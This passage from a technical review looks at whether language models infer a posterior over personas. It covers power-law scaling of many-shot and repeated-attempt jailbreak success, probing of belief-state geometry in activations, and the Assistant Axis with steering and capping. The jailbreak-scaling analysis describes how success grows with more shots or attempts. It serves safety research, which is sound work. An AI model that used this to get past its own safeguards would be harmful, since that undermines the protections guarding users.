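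This agreement is weak evidence for the explanation, because a suitable spread of rates can produce any exponent. Unless someone measures the spread separately, α is again fitted to the results rather than predicted. It is also unclear why the rates should differ. If one posterior over characters governs the whole conversation, the same examples shift it by the same amount whatever the next request is. Rates could differ if the model inferred narrower traits separately, so that an example was strong evidence about replies to some requests and weak evidence about others.

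The explanation is easy to test. If it is right, the curves for individual requests should be exponential, and the power law should appear only in their average. Published plots of long contexts generally show averages.

Novikov derives power laws from another kind of variation, in how often situations occur. In this model, a learner has to master many separate situations and masters each one the first time it comes up. If all are equally common, the unmastered share falls exponentially with the number of examples, n. If the kth most common has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+β)), the unmastered share falls as n^(−β/(1+β)), because some rare situations always remain unseen. When β is 1, it falls as n^(−0.5). For a persona, the situations might be its many small habits, of which each example reveals a few. But mastering one situation in this model never helps with another, whereas language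 models generalise from examples.

These mechanisms can produce the same curve, and Novikov concludes that a learning curve's shape is weak evidence about the learner's internal structure. Psychologists earlier faced a similar problem with human skill learning. *Seer* quotes a review in which plotting practice times on logarithmic axes "always yields a straight line, more or less", yet people can get faster at a task without updating probabilities over characters.

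### Averaging inside the attention mechanism

Anil and colleagues proposed that the power law comes from the attention mechanism instead. In their toy model, earlier layers summarise each example as a list of numbers. One attention head, a single unit of that mechanism, then averages the summaries of all n examples, and the later layers use this average to answer the request.

The average over n random examples differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Positive and negative differences have opposite effects on the probability of the reply, so to a first approximation they cancel. The remaining effect depends on the square of the difference, so it shrinks as 1/n. The expected probability therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1, and so does the negative log-likelihood if the limiting probability isn't zero.

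A second effect in the model has the same exponent. Attention heads often give some weight to a marker at the start of the text, and as the number of examples n grows, the marker's share of attention falls roughly as 1/n.

Arora and colleagues object that the toy model predicts a plain power law, whereas curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. That objection is not decisive, because the toy derivation only describes what happens when n is large. The fixed exponent is a bigger problem, as it was for d/(2n). The toy model also doesn't explain why the examples change the reply. It only describes how the noise in their average fades, which would happen equally in a model learning capital cities. Anil and colleagues left it to future work to test whether real models use these mechanisms.

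### How well a Bayesian curve fits

Arora and colleagues compared four curves. The Bayesian one is essentially the two-character model with an added coefficient for how much each example counts. The others were the power law, its bounded version, and a logistic function of log n, which also approaches a power law as n grows. They measured error as the root-mean-square error divided by the average value.

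| Curve | Seven real models | Synthetic data, all points fitted | Synthetic data, predicted from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.168 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Logistic in log n | 0.160 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

The real models were instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, tested on reasoning and safety tasks. Most differences between the curves were not statistically significant. Nearly all of the Bayesian curve's advantage over the power law comes from one model, Gemma 7B. Without it, the averages are 0.163 and 0.164.

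A two-character curve can fit this well, even though its tail has the wrong shape, because Arora and colleagues measured errors in probabilities. Negative log-likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.000002 correspond to probabilities of 99% and 99.9998%. That difference is huge on the logarithmic plots of the 2024 experiments but adds almost nothing to an error measured in probabilities. The comparison shows that the Bayesian curve describes the main rise about as well as its rivals, but it barely tests the tail, where an exponential and a power law differ.

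The Bayesian curve's best result is its extrapolation on synthetic data. The researchers trained small transformers on text from five hidden sources and predicted the last 95% of each curve from the first 5%. The test favoured the Bayesian formula because the data matched its assumption of a mixture of a few fixed sources. The advantage also depended on a simplification that reduced the number of adjustable parameters. Without it, the formula had an error of 0.182, the highest in the comparison.

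In the fits to Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered only the prior of unsafe behaviour, which agrees with the earlier finding about C and α. This did not always hold in the synthetic experiments. A little supervised training on one source mostly changed the priors, but heavier training also made the models worse at imitating the other sources. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs lowered the probabilities that the models gave to typical text from every source, even the favoured one. All four curves fitted less well as this training continued.

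### Repeated attempts and barriers of different heights

Success over repeated independent attempts at the same request has also been described as a power law, this time in the number of attempts N. Attractors seem to fit this case well. One can picture the model in a safe basin, separated from an unsafe one by a barrier that each attempt is a new chance to cross.

Let the barrier for a given request have height E, and let each attempt succeed with probability e^(−E). The chance that all N attempts fail is

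(1 − e^(−E))^N ≈ exp(−N × e^(−E))

For any single request this falls exponentially. A power law can appear only in the average over requests. After N attempts, most requests with barriers lower than log N have given way, and most of those with higher barriers have not. If the proportion of barriers higher than E falls as e^(−νE), the proportion of requests that still hold out is

Γ(1 + ν) × N^(−ν)

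*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found the main features of this account in real data. For each mathematics problem or jailbreak request, the negative log of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the negative log of the average success rate across them followed a power law. The power law came from a surplus of cases in which a single attempt almost never succeeded.

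Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only approximate. If barrier heights follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, very high barriers are rarer than the formula above requires, and the exponent grows with the number of attempts. For large N it is roughly

(log N − μ) / σ²

Biroli fitted a mean of 4.40 and a standard deviation of 1.76 to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With these values, the more exact version of the formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000.

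The measurements support this drift. In one case, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without levelling off. A law with a drifting exponent, fitted to at most 100 attempts per request, also predicted the results up to 10,000 attempts better than a law with a fixed exponent. For two Qwen models, its typical error in the base-10 logarithm of the share of requests not yet jailbroken was 0.09, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 for the fixed-exponent law.

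Others had reported that the power law eventually turns into an exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests, 400 in the main tests. Once nearly all of them have succeeded, the average depends on the single hardest request, whose chance of failing falls exponentially. In random subsets of the requests, the change came later when the subset was larger, as this explanation predicts.

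These experiments covered only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the absolute success rates are unreliable. When a person checked a sample, only 14% of the replies that the main automated judge had labeled unsafe were harmful. But the exponent also drifted under a stricter judge, so the evidence against a fixed exponent looks fairly good for these models.

The case for real barriers is weaker. Any success probability p can be written as e^(−E) by defining E as −log p, so the arithmetic works equally well if p comes from a posterior over characters. Biroli also predicts, on physical grounds, that part of the barrier should shrink in proportion to 1/T as the temperature T rises, and the data fit this prediction. But sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so some dependence of this kind is built into the sampling.

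### Why the two power laws are different

The number of examples n and the number of attempts N affect jailbreak success in different ways. Examples accumulate in one context, and each can change the probability of the next reply. Independent attempts don't share a context, so earlier attempts don't affect later ones. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, but the chance on each attempt stays at 1%. In the two-character example, the unwanted reply also starts at 1%, but five examples raise its probability above 50%.

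For repeated attempts, the exponent ν describes how widely requests vary in difficulty while the model's probabilities stay fixed. For long contexts, the exponent α describes how quickly those probabilities change, or how much that speed varies between requests. Only α is relevant to how much text it takes to change a character. A model could have a very stable persona in long conversations and still give an unwanted reply in one of every thousand new conversations.

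The mathematics is still similar enough that Biroli's doubt applies here too. If the power law in n comes from averaging over different rates, its exponent stays constant only when the slowest rates have a particular distribution. If the logarithms of the rates followed a bell curve, the exponent would drift upwards here too. The 2024 experiments covered only about two orders of magnitude in n, too short a range to rule out a slow drift.

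## What the model's internal activations show

Most of the evidence comes from what models write or from the probabilities they assign to possible replies. To test the strong claim that the network itself computes a posterior over characters and uses it, researchers have to look at activations. They have found quantities there that resemble posteriors, most clearly in small models. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether a persona has a basin of attraction.

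### How a direction can carry log odds

In Qwen3.5-9B, the activations at each token and layer are a list of 4,096 numbers. A direction is a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the activations' position along that direction.

The network's last step works this way. It has one direction, w, for every token in its vocabulary, and the position of the final activations, h, along that direction is the token's score. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. For the ratio of two probabilities the total cancels, which leaves

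log [P(yes) / P(no)] = (w_yes − w_no) · h

The log odds of two answers therefore correspond exactly to the position of h along one direction. Moving h a fixed distance along any given direction changes the log odds by the same amount, whatever the text.

The strong claim requires something similar for characters, in earlier layers. In the example with curt and friendly replies, the position along a "rogue" direction would represent the log odds, starting at −4.60, rising by 1.10 with each curt reply and falling by 0.69 with each friendly one. A network could instead store the probability itself. The two are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range but not at the ends. For example, a fall from 1% to 0.01% changes the probability by less than one percentage point but doubles the size of the log odds.

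Researchers usually look for such quantities with a linear probe, a regression that predicts the quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Small models with known sources

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, gave the first demonstration that activations can encode a probability over hidden states. They trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models with three to five states and two or three different tokens. Because they had built the sources, they could calculate the correct posterior after any text. If b is the list of probabilities over the source's states and T(x) is the table of probabilities of emitting token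 x while moving from one state to another, the update is

new b = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

This is the rule for changing characters, with hidden states in place of characters.

With three states, every posterior is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For one of the sources, the possible posteriors form a fractal. A linear probe recovered nearly the same fractal from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations. The fractal appeared gradually during training and vanished when the researchers shuffled which posterior belonged to which text.

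A second source emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on both. Many different posteriors for this source imply the same next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would merge them. The distances between activations matched the distances between posteriors well (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95) but matched the distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). In this case the posterior was split across several layers.

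Shai and colleagues point out that they showed only that the network represents the posterior. They did not test whether it uses the posterior to do Bayesian updates.

Bayes's rule is awkward for a transformer, because each update starts from the result of the previous one, while attention processes all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how small transformers get around this. Attention starts from the source's long-run probabilities and adds a separate correction for each earlier token:

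b ≈ long-run b + Σ [b given only that token − long-run b]

The attention layer treats each token as if it were the only evidence. The MLP layer, which processes each position separately, then adjusts the result so that it is close to the full posterior.

The corrections shrink with distance, at the same rate as the source's current state becomes independent of its earlier states. For one source the factor was 0.55 per token, so a token five places back counted about 5% as much as a new one. The network's attention weights closely matched this prediction. By the same calculation, the illustrative rates for changing characters give a factor of 0.88 per turn. If characters never changed, the factor would be 1 and old evidence would not fade. Giving recent text more weight can therefore be part of a correct update. But Piotrowski and colleagues studied only small transformers and one family of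 sources, and natural language has no single rate at which earlier states stop mattering.

### Larger models and more natural text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to ordinary language, generated by steering Gemma-2-2B along one of eight unrelated directions and switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A new model with 110 million parameters, trained only on this text, had to infer which direction was active. A linear probe of its activations matched the ideal posterior with an R² of 0.49. The probe picked the right direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full information about the process and 12.5% for guessing.

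Most of this came from recognising the current direction from recent text. A control model, trained on text in which any direction could follow any other, still reached 0.41 on the same documents. Only the difference of 0.08 reflects what the new model learned about how the hidden variable moves. Jerpelea did not alter the new model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the model used the posterior.

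*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Most of the hidden Markov models were newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. The language models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the posterior over the hidden states with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

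In a causal test, Balcells and colleagues replaced the posterior in the activations at the last ten letters with a different one, and the models' predictions moved toward those the new posterior implied. Inserting a random posterior had no such effect. The test worked best in the last third of the layers. However, a posterior contains the next-token probabilities, and changing those alone might have been enough to shift the predictions.

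The high R² values should also be interpreted with care, because activations contain thousands of numbers and the probes did surprisingly well even on sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before. For most sources, the probes still did better on the real sequences, by roughly the margin that theory predicts.

With natural text, there is no known posterior to compare the model's activations with. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 13 candidates from a search of Gemma-2-9B's activations for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. It presents them as preliminary because unrelated features can form the same shapes by accident.

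### A mixture of personas in the activations

The most direct study of personas is by Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements typical of one persona (psychopathic, science-loving or agreeable), followed by the words "Another statement about myself:". They recorded the activations in layer 6 of 32 at the end of that line.

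Each persona's vector is the average of its activations over three lists of 128 statements, minus the average for all three personas. The activations for new lists were then described as a weighted mixture of these three vectors, with weights adding up to 1. If the network holds a posterior over the personas, the weights might be its probabilities.

The first three columns of the table give their results for psychopathic statements. The last column shows how a posterior over three fixed personas would change if every statement were as informative as the first appears to be.

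| Statements | Weight on the psychopathic persona | Variation explained by the mixture | Posterior with equal evidence per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 5% | 61% |
| 16 | 60% | 16% | 98% |
| 64 | 73% | 33% | above 99.9% |
| 128 | 95% | 72% | above 99.9% |

The weight moves steadily toward the right persona, as it did for the other two personas and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But it moves much more slowly than a plain posterior would, which fits the finding that later examples count for less. The final jump to 95% is weaker evidence of inference than it looks, because the persona vectors come from lists of 128 statements. Another list of that length should resemble them closely whether or not the network is inferring anything.

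Yan and colleagues also mixed psychopathic and science-loving statements in lists of 32. The weight on the psychopathic persona rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathic statements (correlation 0.985). They take this as a sign that the weights represent graded beliefs, but a posterior over fixed characters would not rise linearly. With 24 statements of one kind and 8 of the other, the surplus of 16 would make the first persona about a hundred times more probable, even at the low rate of evidence in the table. The weight instead moved about three quarters of the way toward that persona.

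Averaging the statements would produce a straight line, and averaging is the easiest operation for attention to perform. A posterior over a continuous range of characters would also produce one, if the model inferred that the writer is three-quarters psychopathic. This second explanation fits the graded characters that helped to explain the power law in jailbreaks, but the experiment can't distinguish it from simple averaging.

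In another version, the model received questions with the persona's yes-or-no answers, as in the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues. The weight on the right persona correlated at 0.92 with the log odds of the matching answer. Both quantities rise with the number of examples, so the correlation is weaker support than its size suggests.

The causal evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial sequences. In these models, the weights closely followed the true posterior, and setting them to chosen values shifted the predictions accordingly. In one experiment, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions and those implied by the chosen weights fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Assigning the vectors to the wrong sources largely removed the effect. Yan and colleagues call their evidence from pretrained models observational and say that steering along the persona vectors has yet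 to be done.

The small transformers also learned sources that were absent from their training data, using a separate part of the activations. Removing the part that represented familiar sources eliminated everything the network had learned about them from the context, but only 13% of what it had learned about new ones. Removing the other part eliminated nearly 100% of what it had learned about new sources, but only 2% of what it had learned about familiar ones. If language models are similar, choosing among known characters and building a new one from the context may be different processes, and a posterior over a fixed list of characters would describe only the first.

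### Surprise at role-played text

If a model holds a posterior over characters, that posterior should also affect how well the model predicts text by a character it doesn't expect. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answer a question about looking at the stars in three roles: a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then measured the surprise, or negative log-likelihood, of each token in these answers under two system prompts, the original role and "You are a helpful assistant".

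Under the assistant prompt, average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high as under the role prompt. By token 80, the gap had narrowed considerably. This is consistent with the model initially assigning more probability to the Assistant and gradually shifting it to the pirate.

This demonstration uses only three answers, and a model that merely picked up the text's vocabulary would show the same decline. The total excess surprise would be a stricter test, because for a Bayesian predictor it has to stop growing, and the average can fall while the total still grows. For example, if the average gap fell from 1 at token 20 to 0.5 at token 80, the total would still have doubled from 20 to 40.

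The rest of the study relates surprise to activations. For 22 personas, G. measured the distance between the persona's average activations and the Assistant's in layer 5 of 80. This distance had a correlation of 0.73 with the average log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the model predicted a persona's writing when playing that persona than when playing the Assistant. Differences in activations between characters thus reflect, at least roughly, how strongly the evidence favors one character over another.

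When the model played a persona and had to say whether it had written a text, the Assistant served as a baseline. For distinctive personas such as the pirate and the dragon, the model's answer was best predicted by how much less surprising the text was under the persona than under the Assistant, and the text's real author mattered less. G. tried 22 other personas as the baseline, and the Assistant still ranked among the top three for seven of the eight most distinctive personas.

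G. suggests that the model runs a likelihood-ratio test with the Assistant as the alternative hypothesis, but calls this speculative and did not test it directly. The results show that the Assistant is special, but they don't show that it is an attractor, because a model can compare every character with the Assistant without moving back toward it.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that measures how close the model is to its default character. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, they collected answers to 240 questions under five prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that fully adopted it. They also averaged the activations over answers in the default character. The direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, is the default average minus the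 mean of the role averages.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the roles differ most, gave a similar direction. This second result matters because comparing any two groups of answers would give some direction. The default Assistant was almost at one end of the first component and somewhere in the middle of the others. Gemma's pretrained version had nearly the same components, so post-training seems to have placed the Assistant in an existing space of characters.

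Along this axis, the models stayed near the Assistant during coding and writing but drifted away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept them close, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience moved them away.

In the same conversations, a reply's position depended mostly on the latest user message, which seemed to count against both a slowly accumulating total of evidence and a deep attractor basin. The content of that message predicted the reply's position with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77, but it predicted the change from the previous reply with an R² of only 0.10.

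Simple accumulation predicts the opposite of the observed pattern, since the latest message would be the new evidence and should explain the change in position better than the position itself. But these results don't show how much memory the model has. In a model with no memory, if the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position and the effects of successive messages correlate at 0.56, the message would explain 10% of the variation in the change, as observed. Alternatively, the topic could fix the position in the first turn and the model could hold it there. The latest message would still predict the position well, because it reveals the topic, but would explain almost none of the variation in the change.

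A regression that included both the latest message and the previous position would be more informative, but Lu and colleagues compared only position and change. It would be better still to run an experiment in which the model gets the same coding question after ten turns of therapy and after ten turns of coding. If the replies had the same position on the axis, the model's earlier character would have little effect on its current one.

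The evidence that the axis affects behaviour is stronger. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim a human name or a life history, and steering toward it reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign a persona. Lu and colleagues also tried "activation capping", which raises the activations to a set minimum along the axis whenever they fall below it. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

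These interventions show that the position on the axis influences which character the model expresses, but not that the position is a probability. Capping also isn't evidence of a natural restoring force, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

### Looking for a basin

The closest thing to a restoring force in these studies acts between layers. When Balcells and colleagues changed the posterior in roughly the first third of the network, later layers often restored the original, except in the Gemma models. Jerpelea found that later layers also undid steering at a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, and had to steer at many layers instead.

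This self-repair happens while the model computes a single token, so it can't bring a persona back over several turns. It also doesn't require an attractor, because later layers can recompute the posterior from the original text, which is still in the context.

The regions that Ko and Geiping found in debates come from embeddings of the finished replies. They don't show what the model's activations were, because two replies with similar wording could come from quite different activations.

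Only the text carries over from one turn to the next, so a basin that lasts over many turns would have to operate through that text, with Assistant-like activations producing Assistant-like replies, which in turn produce Assistant-like activations. Activations therefore can't reveal a second memory that persists between turns, but they can measure distance better than word counts or embeddings. A randomised test of recovery, with a disturbance in half of the conversations, could track each reply's position on the Assistant Axis.
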